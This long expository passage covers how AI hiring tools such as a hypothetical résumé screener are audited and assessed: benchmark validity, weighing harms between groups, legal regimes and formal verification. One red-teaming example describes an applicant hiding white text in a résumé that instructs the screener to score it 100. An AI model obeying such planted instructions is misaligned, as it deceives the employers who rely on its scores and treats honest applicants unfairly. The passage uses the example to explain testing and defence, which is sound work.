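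A vendor may instead point to the results of its underlying language model on a public benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two benchmarks for the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and that benchmarks for different things should agree less. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, failed this test. Its ranking of models by accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The difference averaged 0.15, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

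The questions may explain why. One mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct response is that nobody can tell from the text. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues point out that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. They don't treat every weak correlation as a fault, since "bias" may cover several separate things. Even so, an employer shouldn't take a good BBQ result as evidence that a screener treats applicants fairly.

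Poorly defined constructs are common in this field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of these used contested definitions or none at all, and for almost half, the developers reported no evidence or argument that the benchmark measured what they claimed.

### Comparing and weighing

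Suppose the panel judges suitability accurately enough. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 are suitable, 40 of them in group A and 60 in group B. The employer's recruiters now read every résumé and find 60 of the 100, while the screener finds 75.

| | Suitable applicants | Old process misses | Screener misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 40 | 16 (40%) | 18 (45%) |
| **Group B** | 60 | 24 (40%) | 7 (12%) |
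| **Everyone** | 100 | 40 (40%) | 25 (25%) |

The vendor's claim is correct, and an auditor could approve it. But the 15 extra people are a net figure, because group B gained 17 and group A lost 2. Whether the screener is better than the old process depends on how the employer weighs group A's loss against group B's gain.

An employer who counts every suitable applicant equally will prefer the screener by 15. Now suppose the employer gives each group A applicant a weight of *w*, with group B applicants at 1. The net gain is:

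**17 − 2w**

This reaches zero when *w* is 8.5, so an employer who only adds up gains and losses would have to give each applicant from group A more than 8.5 times the weight of one from group B to prefer the old process.

Some people would reject the sum altogether, perhaps because they think an employer shouldn't adopt a tool that leaves either group worse off. The screener fails by that rule. Others might object mainly to the gap between the groups, which grows from zero to 33 percentage points. A suitable person in group A would be almost four times as likely to be missed as one in group B. But the gap can't be the only thing that matters, because a process that rejected everybody would have no gap either. Anyone who prefers the old process because it has no gap has to accept that it misses 17 more people in group B and only 2 fewer in group A.

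*Key Evaluation Checklist* (Scriven, 2004) has terms for these positions. A "star" is the weight given to a criterion. A "bar" is a minimum standard, and a system that fails it is rejected, however well it does on everything else. The weight *w* is a star, and "no group worse off" is a bar. When people disagree about the screener, it helps to know whether they may be disagreeing about the size of a weight or about whether there should be a bar at all.

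An evaluator can turn stars into a total by scoring each criterion, multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose the employer gives the hit rate a weight of 5, equal treatment 4 and speed 3, and marks each out of 10. The screener gets 8, 2 and 10, for a total of 78, and narrowly beats the old process, which gets 6, 10 and 2, for a total of 76. But if the employer lowers the weight on speed from 3 to 2, the old process wins by 74 to 68. Scriven regards this method as invalid, although many people use it. An assessor who uses it should at least show how easily a change in the weights can reverse the result.

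The alternative is to publish a profile, which shows the result on each criterion separately. The employer, who has to answer for the final choice, then decides how many missed applicants a gain in speed is worth.

An assessor who compares the screener only with the old process would miss other options. Scriven recommends looking for "critical competitors", other ways to get similar benefits for about the same resources or less, and suggests including a cheaper option and a stronger, costlier one. For example, the employer could have a second recruiter read every résumé and pass anyone whom either recruiter likes. If each recruiter missed 40% of suitable people and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same person 16% of the time (0.40 × 0.40). Together they would find about 84 of the 100 suitable people, with no gap between the groups. In practice, recruiters probably overlook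 many of the same people, so the two would find fewer than 84, and reading everything twice is expensive.

A ranking isn't enough, because the best of three screeners may still be bad. Scriven distinguishes ranking, which puts things in order, from grading, which judges each one against a fixed standard such as "acceptable". A buyer needs a ranking to choose between products and a grade to decide whether to buy any of them.

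### Assessing before use and after it

The figures for the screener require a trial on real applications, but an employer often has to decide before anyone has run one. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, separates two kinds of work that people call "algorithmic impact assessment". The people who build or commission a system usually carry out an algorithmic risk assessment before it is in use, ideally with monitoring afterwards. An algorithmic impact evaluation studies the system's effects on a population once it is in use. Researchers and policymakers usually do this, and they may need data from the organisation that runs the system.

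In Canada, for example, a federal directive requires the officials responsible for an automated decision system to fill in an online questionnaire about the reasons for the project, the stakes of the decisions, how vulnerable the affected people are and the type of technology. The answers determine a risk level, and a higher level can bring further requirements. European law also requires assessments of some systems, under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation and Article 27 of the AI Act, as *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) notes.

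*Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* describes how Hasan, Brown and colleagues assess risks for clients. They first list as many possible harms as they can, using research, news reports and conversations with developers, customers and users. They decide which harms matter most only after the list is done, which makes it less likely that someone dismisses a harm before anyone has thought about it. They then multiply each harm's likelihood by its magnitude, and do the same for the closest alternative that doesn't use AI.

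Suppose an assessor rates the wrongful rejection of a suitable applicant at 3 out of 10 for severity and a leak of the applicant's personal data at 8. The chance of wrongful rejection is 40% with the old process and 25% with the screener, so the expected harm per suitable applicant falls from 1.2 to 0.75. The chance of a leak might rise from 0.2% to 1%, which would raise its expected harm from 0.016 to 0.08. Wrongful rejection is still the larger risk even though the screener reduces it, but the screener makes the expected harm from a leak five times as large.

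Averages can be misleading here too. For suitable applicants in group A, the expected harm from wrongful rejection rises from 1.2 to 1.35. Hasan and colleagues similarly argue that if self-driving cars hit fewer pedestrians overall but the remaining accidents disproportionately affected people of colour, an assessor should still treat the harm as significant. The severity ratings are also value judgements, although they look like measurements once they are in a formula.

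Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), from an American research institute, warns that these assessments measure impacts, which differ from harms. An impact is a measurable stand-in that people construct so that institutions can act on it, while a harm is what someone actually suffers. In hiring, different error rates for men and women would be an impact, and unfair exclusion from a job would be the harm. An assessor can report the error rates precisely and still learn little about the harm, because a rejected applicant with three other offers has lost much less than one who has been out of work for a year.

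A system can also cause harm without malfunctioning. Data & Society gives the example of facial recognition, which can lead to a wrongful arrest when it makes a mistake but can also discourage people from attending a protest when it works as its designers intended. An assessor who looks only for errors will miss the second kind of harm.

Environmental assessment, an older practice, is a useful model for choosing what to compare a system with. When a petroleum company wanted to drill dozens of gas wells in Wyoming in 2014, its consultants compared the plan with a smaller one and with what would happen to the land if nobody built anything. An employer could similarly compare the screener with a more limited use, such as having it decide only which résumés a recruiter reads first, and with not buying it.

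Any single assessment has a timing problem. Before a system is in use, an assessor can still change the design but has to guess at many of the effects, and by the time the effects are easier to see, some people have already suffered them. Data & Society lists premature, purely retrospective and one-off assessments among the ways the process can fail. An employer would do better to assess the screener before buying it, write down what they expect to happen, and check those expectations after a few months.

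An evaluation done after a system is in use can also fail to measure whether the system serves its purpose. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its child-welfare staff a software-generated risk score to help them decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Researchers at Stanford later compared the periods before and after. They found moderate improvements in accuracy for the cases that staff chose to investigate, small decreases for those they didn't, and no large or consistent differences across racial groups. The county changed its policies along with the software, so a before-and-after comparison alone can't show which of them caused the results. The researchers noted that more work could connect these results to children's safety and wellbeing, which the service is meant to protect. The Ada Lovelace Institute also reports a concern that the study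 lent legitimacy to such tools and encouraged their spread.

This narrowness seems typical. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers on evaluating AI, of which 83% covered technical performance, 30% covered evaluation centred on people, and only 15% covered both.

### What to report

An assessor who reports that the screener is "15 points better" should tell buyers which alternative it was compared with and why. The report should also give results for each affected group, including people who will never read it. In his checklist, Scriven counts everyone a programme affects, directly or indirectly, and notes that many of them may not know it exists. For the screener, these people include rejected applicants and possibly the employer's existing staff.

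The report should also say how uncertain the results are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports, from the same review of 445 benchmarks, that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If the 100 suitable applicants are a random sample of future applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the screener's miss rate in group A runs from about 31% to 60%. The recruiters' old rate of 40% is well inside that range, so there is little evidence that the screener is worse for group A. For group B, the interval is about 6% to 22%, so the improvement is clear. The gap between the groups is also clear, with an interval of 16 to 51 percentage points.

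The break-even weight, above which the old process comes out ahead, is uncertain for the same reason. If the screener misses 60% of group A, that group loses 8 people instead of 2, and the break-even weight falls from 8.5 to about 2.1. If it misses only 31%, both groups gain and the employer has no loss to weigh, although the gap would remain. An employer who finds the choice hard might therefore learn more from testing a few hundred more applications than from arguing about the weight.

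Finally, the report should state the value judgements behind its conclusion, such as the weights, any bars, the severity ratings and the definition of a suitable applicant, so that readers can substitute their own.

### Right rules and contested values

Kroll distinguishes two meanings of "correct". In the usual engineering sense, a system is correct if it follows the rules people set for it. In the other sense, it is correct if those rules are right for the setting, given the values at stake. If past managers undervalued people in group A, a screener that faithfully copies their rankings is correct only in the first sense.

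Validation can miss this difference, because engineers often check a system against its customers' needs. An employer might be completely satisfied with a screener that finds enough good staff but leaves out most of group A. The rules would then suit the employer, but they could still be the wrong rules.

The most serious objection to assessing worth is that putting a value judgment into a formula makes it look like a finding. An assessor can count missed applicants, but no experiment can determine how many people in group B one person in group A should count for, because that number is a moral or political choice.

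Jacobs and Wallach accept much of this. They call fairness an "essentially contested" construct, one that people understand in different and sometimes incompatible ways. They discuss COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The company replied that a high-risk label meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS can't satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. The two sides wanted different things from a fair system, although their argument looked mathematical. Jacobs and Wallach think people should argue openly about the values in such disputes, because arguing in mathematical terms excludes many of those who have most to lose.

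Their argument is a much stronger objection to hiding the weighing than to doing it. The employer will choose some process, and every choice implies a view about group A's loss. An assessor can make that view explicit and show how much it affects the conclusion. If everyone involved would put *w* somewhere between 1 and 5, they can disagree about the exact figure and still agree, on the original numbers, that the screener's gains outweigh its losses. If some of them insist that no group may end up worse off, the assessor can report that the dispute is about that rule and that more precise weights won't resolve it. The *Program Evaluations Metaevaluation Checklist*, a tool for evaluating evaluations, similarly recommends that when credible values conflict, the evaluator present the alternative interpretations that follow from them.

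Scriven goes further and defends the objectivity of evaluation itself. He argues that individual evaluators have biases, but so do individual scientists, and a group of people with varied politics can still reach conclusions that everyone has good reason to accept. That seems right for a claim such as "this screener is unreliable", but it is less convincing for the value of *w*, since people may agree on all the evidence and still disagree about how large *w* should be. An assessor can claim objectivity for the figures, and for what follows from each weight, without claiming it for the choice of weight.

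Where people can't agree on a rule in advance, Kroll suggests giving someone the authority to review decisions afterwards and separate the acceptable from the unacceptable. An employer could have an outside panel read a sample of the rejected résumés each quarter, with the power to suspend the screener. That power matters because, as Data & Society argues, an assessment produces accountability only if somebody outside the organisation can question it and impose consequences. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that Facebook acted against the recommendations of a human rights assessment it had commissioned on Myanmar.

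Publishing a weight doesn't make it fair, and the employer would still have more influence over it than the applicants. But an employer who sets *w* at 1 without disclosing it has also made a value judgement, and the applicants can't dispute it if they don't know about it.

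## How researchers, standards and laws use the two words

An employer who receives a document titled "AI audit" can't tell from the title whether its authors checked the vendor's 75% claim against records, tested the screener for bias, or listed the ways it could harm applicants. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) note in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that people in different fields often use "audit" and "assessment" interchangeably. One convention among several keeps "audit" for a check against stated criteria and "assessment" for a measurement of quality, risk or worth.

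### Rival definitions

Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the general term. It covers evaluation, which means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation, and verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true. Measuring the screener's hit rate would be evaluation, and confirming the vendor's claim of 75% would be verification. They treat an audit as one kind of assessment, in which a qualified examiner systematically reviews evidence to give assurance that information is accurate or that a company meets the relevant standards.

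ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard that defines the vocabulary of testing and certification, also uses "assessment" broadly. It defines "conformity assessment" as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, which can be almost exactly what an accountant would call an audit.

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) instead make "audit" the broad word. They define it as any independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as the aim. "Independent" means separate from the team that engineered the system, so another department of the vendor could audit the screener. The target has to be specific, but auditors can sometimes test a stand-in. One audit of Proctorio, a program that monitors students during online exams, tested OpenCV, open-source software that Proctorio uses. The expectations can be as vague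 as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring. Under that rule, a screener that passes 15% of men and 7.5% of women does badly, because the women's rate is half the men's and the rule sets a minimum of 80%.

Requiring an audit to aim at accountability excludes more. Suppose two researchers send the same matched résumés to the screener, one to learn how names affect language models in general and the other to hold the vendor accountable for the result. Only the second has carried out an audit in this sense, although their evidence is identical. The definition suits Birhane and colleagues, who set out to learn whether audits have consequences. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and concluded that only some audits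 lead to the accountability the auditors want. The definition is less useful to an employer, who mainly needs to know how far to trust the result.

Lam and colleagues distinguish audits from risk and impact assessments for two reasons. First, companies typically carry out those assessments themselves, while the audits Lam and colleagues propose require an independent outsider. Second, these audits must end in a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that people can act on it, while a risk assessment can end in a prioritized list of risks. The second reason is stronger, because outsiders also assess risks for clients, and their involvement doesn't make the work an audit. Lam and colleagues still call one of their two approaches to auditing "direct assessment".

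Meßmer and Degeling distinguish audits from assessments by scope. In their usage, an algorithm audit tests a hypothesis on a dataset or within a system, while a risk or impact assessment tries to anticipate what will happen in society outside the system. Sending matched résumés to the screener would be an audit, and predicting the screener's effect on long-term unemployment would be an assessment.

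The same work can get different labels under these definitions. If outside consultants rank the screener's twelve main risks for an employer, Brundage and colleagues would call the result an assessment, and Birhane and colleagues would quite possibly call it an audit. Lam and colleagues would not call it an audit, because it has no pass-or-fail result.

Researchers also disagree about what to call auditors, and not only about the term "third-party". The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to hire "independent" auditors. Birhane and colleagues classify these auditors as "internal" because they have a contract with the company they examine. Meßmer and Degeling call these audits "second-party" for the same reason. Lam and colleagues count a paid auditor as external if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. An employer should find out who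 paid the auditor, who chose the auditor, and what else the auditor sells to the company.

### The argument for separation

With so many definitions in use, it might seem easier to give up the distinction. The main argument for keeping it is short:

1. An audit needs criteria that someone has fixed in advance.
2. The worth of a system often has no agreed criteria.
3. So a verdict on worth is not an audit finding.

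The argument supports only a slightly weaker conclusion. The second premise includes the word "often", so the conclusion can cover only the cases where that premise holds. "Fixed" and "agreed" also mean different things, because one person can fix a criterion that nobody else accepts.

A small calculation supports the first premise. Suppose the screener really finds 70% of suitable applicants, and an examiner tests it on a random sample of 100 of them. By luck, it will find 75% or more of the sample about 16% of the time. Now suppose the vendor has five definitions of "suitable", the true rate is 70% under each, and the examiner tests each on a separate sample. If the vendor can pick a definition after seeing the results, there is about a 59% chance that at least one will show a rate of 75% or more. Choosing the definition beforehand keeps that chance at about 16%.

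Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves, and to adjust the scope of an audit as issues emerge, because otherwise auditors might only validate the methods a company has already picked. Auditors can write their own criteria and still do so before seeing the results. An auditor who discovers halfway through that the screener garbles accented names can add a test for it, as long as the auditor discloses in the report that the test was added late.

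An auditor can also fix a criterion without revealing every test. Lam and colleagues want the criteria to be public, and Brundage and colleagues want to protect them against gaming. An auditor can achieve much of both aims by publishing the requirement that the screener find 75% of suitable applicants while keeping the test résumés secret.

Vague criteria are a harder problem. If the criterion is that hiring software should respect human dignity, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the screener without either making a mistake. Both might learn something useful about it, but an employer couldn't treat either conclusion as a check. The first premise should therefore require criteria that are specific as well as fixed.

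The second premise is true less often than it seems. If a rival screener finds more suitable applicants in both groups, passes fewer unsuitable ones and costs less, every employer who cares only about those things should prefer it, however they weigh them. People also agree on many minimum standards, sometimes because a law sets them. They disagree when a gain on one criterion comes with a loss on another, as when the screener finds 17 more people in group B and 2 fewer in group A. Most purchases involve such a trade-off, if only between quality and price.

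Agreement can also develop over time, as it did in accounting, but AI auditing is at a much earlier stage. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dating from 2023. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for AI legislation, so it has a reason to describe the gap in standards as large.

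The argument therefore succeeds for contested trade-offs. It doesn't show that nobody could ever audit a claim about a system's quality.

### Turning worth into criteria

A critic of the separation can reply that once an employer writes down what would make the screener worth buying, an auditor can check whether it qualifies. Two employers might use the figures from the earlier trial, in which the screener found 22 of the 40 suitable applicants in group A and 53 of the 60 in group B, while the old process found 60% of each group. One employer requires a process to find at least 70% of all suitable applicants, and the other requires at least 60% of those in each group.

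| | At least 70% overall | At least 60% in each group |
|---|---|---|
| **Screener** | Passes, with 75% | Fails, with 55% in group A |
| **Old process** | Fails, with 60% | Passes, with 60% in both |

Even if an auditor got all four results right, the two employers would still make opposite choices. The trial results can't determine which rule is better, so whoever wrote each rule made the value judgement. The auditor has found that the screener meets the first employer's 70% rule. Anyone who concludes from this that the screener is worth buying has also accepted the rule, which the auditor didn't check.

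Who writes the criteria therefore matters a great deal. A vendor can choose a standard that its product already meets, whereas a legislature is at least answerable to some of the applicants. Several groups may also write the criteria in turn. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires impact assessments for certain uses of personal data, including some kinds of scoring. Meßmer and Degeling describe how a European working group first published general guidelines for these assessments, national data protection authorities then published more detailed ones, and civil society organisations added to those. Each step involved choices that the law had left open. Lam and colleagues mention the concern that companies could gain control of this kind of work and shape audit standards to suit themselves.

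Auditors can't avoid value judgements entirely, even when someone else supplies the criteria. They have to decide how large an error is material. In their audits of hiring tools, Lam and colleagues also judge whether a company had good reasons for its choices. The separation is therefore a matter of degree. The more specific a criterion is, the less the result depends on the auditor's own values. An auditor can add an opinion on whether the screener is a good product, but the report should present it separately from the findings on the criteria.

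### Hard cases

Much of the work that people do on AI systems doesn't come labelled as either an audit or an assessment. Applied strictly, the three main definitions classify four common examples as follows:

| | Brundage and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues | Lam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A benchmark score that the vendor publishes** | Evaluation, so an assessment | An audit only if a separate team ran the test for accountability | Not an audit |
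| **A red-team exercise by outsiders** | An assessment, and possible evidence for an audit | An audit if it tests a named system for accountability | Not an audit unless it checks set criteria |
| **A journalist's investigation** | An assessment | Usually an audit | Not an audit |
| **A safety certificate** | A possible result of an audit | A possible result of an audit | The last step of an audit |

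A benchmark score is a measurement, so it belongs with assessments. But if a vendor tells buyers that its model scores at least 80% on a named benchmark, an independent examiner who checks that claim is doing an audit. The examiner would need to know which version of the model the vendor tested and whether the model's training data included the benchmark questions. Even if the score is correct, the benchmark may not measure anything the buyer cares about.

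In a red-team exercise, people deliberately try to make a system fail. For example, a tester might add white text to a white page, invisible to a recruiter, instructing the screener to give a score of 100. If the vendor claims that hidden text never changes a score, one successful attempt refutes the claim, and the exercise has worked as an audit test. If 500 attempts all fail, the result is harder to interpret, because testers choose their attacks and next year's applicants may think of better ones. If the attempts were random, an auditor could say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.6%. Without a claim to check, a red-team exercise is an assessment of the system's weaknesses.

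The most disagreement is over whether journalists' work counts as an audit. Lam and colleagues observe that journalists usually call it an "analysis" or "investigation", although researchers often cite it as an exemplary audit. They don't count it as an audit, partly because journalists lack formal access to the system, and more fundamentally because its purpose is to expose faults, while an audit in their sense offers assurance.

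Neither reason seems decisive if an audit means an independent check. A reporter who collects applications from 800 suitable people and compares the screener's decisions with the 75% claim has checked that claim against evidence. The lack of access limits the conclusion, because the reporter may not know which version of the screener made the decisions. The reporter's motive is a reason to examine how they found the 800 people, just as the vendor's fee is a reason to examine a paid auditor's methods. If the reporter also interviews rejected applicants about lost income, that part of the investigation is an assessment of harm.

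A certificate may record the result of an audit, and it is only as good as the examination behind it. "Certified safe" may mean only that the auditor found that the screener met twelve criteria, although it sounds like a judgment of the screener's worth. Whether meeting the criteria makes the screener safe depends on who chose them and what they left out. Certificates can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's findings state the conditions under which they hold, and lapse when those conditions change. An employer who lowers the screener's cut-off from 60 to 50 may be using a version that the certificate never covered.

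### What European law requires

In the Digital Services Act, the two words refer to separate duties. Article 34 requires very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services, such as harm to elections or to people's mental health. They must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Article 37 requires them to pay an independent organisation to audit them at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess risks, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

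The audit is thus partly an audit of the platform's own assessment. The platform judges how serious a risk is, and the auditor judges whether the platform did what the law requires. In February 2023, when regulators were still working on the detailed audit rules, Meßmer and Degeling predicted that auditors would mainly check whether a platform had carried out and documented its risk assessment, and pay less attention to whether the assessment was valid. If an auditor worked that way, a platform could use a poor measure of harm to teenagers, report that the risk was low, and still receive a positive opinion.

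Article 40 of the Act gives approved researchers access to data so that they can study the same risks the platforms measure. They can report that a harm is larger than a platform believes without judging whether the platform broke the law.

The EU's AI Act is more relevant to the résumé screener's vendor, because the screener isn't an online platform. The Act classifies software that filters job applications as high-risk. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. This assessment checks the system against criteria that lawmakers set in advance, so it closely resembles an audit, though it has a different name. Lam and colleagues cite an argument by Mökander and others that it should count as one.

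The resemblance is incomplete because Article 43 lets providers of hiring software carry out the assessment themselves. For some other systems, including certain biometric ones, an outside organisation may have to do it. An employer who hears that the screener has passed its European conformity assessment should ask who carried it out.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which could last until 2 December 2027 for hiring software. A vendor needs to check the current consolidated text of the Act before relying on either date.

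### American state laws and the White House accord

Several American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, while Illinois also requires independent verification, according to the law firm Cooley in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois became the first state to do so when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

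An Illinois law will require frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, starting on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company just above the threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

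*IL SB0315* (2026) also makes assessment and audit separate duties. According to LegiScan's summary of the bill, each large developer must publish a framework for how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and update it every year. If the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, then the developer has written part of the criteria. A cautious company that promises a lot could fail an audit that a less careful company passes by promising little.

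Other states are working on rules for who may audit AI systems. The Transparency Coalition, which contributed to several of these bills, reports that California enacted two such laws in 2026. One calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors.

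Under a ban of this kind, the definition of "audit" affects who has to register. If the definition were as broad as that of Birhane and colleagues, a journalist or academic might have to register before testing the screener. If it were closer to that of Lam and colleagues, only people who give formal opinions on compliance would have to. Lawmakers who want to stop unqualified firms from selling assurance have good reason to prefer the narrower definition, because the broader one could discourage the examiners who are most independent of the companies.

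The main federal document is a voluntary accord that President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The "super intelligence" in its title is the president's preferred name for AI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers the accord calls for: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

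The accord is much weaker than a legal duty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The text does raise the possibility of later legislation, in a line quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

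In early December, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish.

So each company is due to hire its auditor at least a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor might use as criteria, which the company will write itself. Hiring the auditor early could help if the auditor points out standards too vague to check. But an auditor who helps write the standards or design the controls will later be examining their own advice. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises a similar concern and argues that the accord doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires. Desai's company sells this kind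 of assurance and could gain from stricter rules, but the concern applies to any auditor who examines their own advice.

The accord's central question, whether a company's controls are working, can also mean two things. Suppose a company builds a monitor to catch 95% of attempts to misuse its model, and an auditor confirms that it does. The monitor works in the sense that it meets its specification, but if people make 10,000 such attempts a year, about 500 will still get past it. The auditor can't tell from the specification whether that is acceptable, because it depends on how much damage those attempts could do and what the alternatives are.

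## Static examination: studying a system without running it

Audits and assessments both require evidence, and an examiner can gather some of it before anyone runs the system. By reading the résumé screener's rules, an examiner can sometimes learn how it would treat any possible résumé, not just the ones submitted in a test.

### What an examiner can learn by reading

Suppose the part of the screener that makes the decision looks like this:

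```python
def passes(app, model, config):
    text = parse(app.file)[:8000]
    score = model.score(text)
    if app.source == "agency_17" and app.gap_months > 24:
        score = min(score, 59)
    return score >= config["cutoff"]
```

The program turns the applicant's file into text and sends the first 8,000 characters to the model, which returns a score. If the applicant came through a particular recruitment agency and has a gap of more than 24 months in their work history, the program caps the score at 59. It then compares the score with the cut-off, which the employer sets in a configuration file.

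A reader of these lines can learn things the vendor may never have mentioned. The model never receives the end of a long résumé, so an academic who lists publications last may get no credit for them. The program relies on other software, `parse`, to read the file. It also contains a branch that disadvantages a small group of people. A branch is a point where a program treats some inputs differently from others.

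Random testing would probably miss that branch. If one applicant in 50 comes through the agency, one in 100 has a gap that long, and the two are unrelated, the rule applies to one applicant in 5,000. An examiner would need a random sample of about 15,000 applications for a 95% chance of including at least one such applicant. Even then, the examiner would see only a rejected applicant with a score below 60, like every other rejected applicant.

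With the cut-off at 60, the examiner can conclude from the branch that nobody from that agency with a gap of more than 24 months can pass, however good their résumé. A fact like this, which is true on every run, is called an invariant. If the employer lowers the cut-off to 50, the invariant no longer holds, because a score of 59 would then pass. The examiner therefore has to read the configuration file along with the code.

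*Accountable Algorithms* recommends using the branches in a program's code to plan tests. If an analyst can establish by reading the code that the program treats a class of inputs identically, testing one input from that class is enough to infer what happens to the rest.

The code doesn't show why the rule exists. An engineer may have added it during a dispute with the agency and forgotten to remove it. A design document or a record of changes might settle the question. Comparing documents with code can also refute a claim. Suppose the vendor says a person reviews every rejection before the applicant hears about it. If the code sends applicants a rejection email as soon as they score below the cut-off, the claim is false for any employer using that code.

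### What careful readers miss

The agency rule is easy to spot in six lines, but real programs can run to millions. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, which many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A visitor could send a server a short message, state that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server made up the difference with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords. The mistake was common and anyone could read the code, but as *Accountable Algorithms* recounts, it got through review and went unnoticed for two years. Even the best commercial tools for finding this type of error missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they searched for.

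A vendor that wanted to hide something in its code could make it much harder for a reader to find than Heartbleed, which nobody was trying to hide. Programmers have competed in an annual contest to write code that looks innocent but miscounts votes or leaks data. Unauthorised code remained for years in security products from the network equipment maker Juniper, despite expert review.

A reader can also understand every line of a program and still predict its behaviour wrongly, because the behaviour depends on other software. Even if the six lines stayed the same, a new version of the library behind `parse` might read two-column résumés straight across the page instead of one column at a time, which would scramble the text that the model receives. The examiner needs to know which version of each dependency the employer uses, and may have to read the code of those dependencies too.

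A program's behavior can also depend on the environment it runs in. Programs often use the time of day as the starting point for generating random numbers. If the screener does this to choose which 5% of rejections a recruiter double-checks, an auditor who has read the code may still be unable to reproduce last Tuesday's selection unless the program recorded the time it used.

### Formal proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input at once. Here is a specification for the screener:

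**If two applications differ only in the gender field, the screener passes both or neither.**

The function uses only the applicant's file, source and gap length, which are identical in the two applications. Both runs therefore produce the same text and score, take the same branch, and compare the result with the same cut-off, so the decisions must match.

This proof depends on several assumptions:

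- `parse` and `model.score` always return the same result for the same input, and neither looks up the applicant's gender elsewhere.
- Nobody changes the model or the configuration between the two runs.
- The programming language and the hardware work as they should.
- The code in the proof is the code that the employer runs.

Any of these could be false. If the model is a language model that picks its words partly at random, the same résumé might pass on one run and fail on another.

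The specification is also limited to the gender *field*. A résumé that mentions captaining a women's football team gives the model much the same information, and the proof would still be valid if the model marked down every such résumé.

For a small enough program, a computer can prove an invariant by checking every case. To check the agency rule at a cut-off of 60, it could try every whole-number score from 0 to 100, every gap from 0 to 600 months and, say, 200 possible sources. That makes about 12 million combinations, which a laptop can check quickly. It can't try every possible résumé of 8,000 characters, so it assumes the model could return any score, and the result holds whatever the model does. Because of that assumption, this method can't show whether the model finds 75% of suitable applicants.

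Larger programs need more elaborate tools. Programmers can use a proof assistant, such as Coq, to write a program together with a proof that a computer checks. Researchers have verified all of seL4, the core of an operating system, and Airbus has used formal verification for flight software. Some programming languages rule out certain mistakes, including the one behind Heartbleed.

A vendor can also ship a program with its proof attached, so that the buyer's computer can check the proof before running the program. This might appeal to an employer that doesn't want to rely on the vendor's account of its own tests. In 2017, *Accountable Algorithms* described complete verification as expensive and largely a job for specialists, but predicted that the cost would fall steeply over the following decades.

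### Rice's theorem

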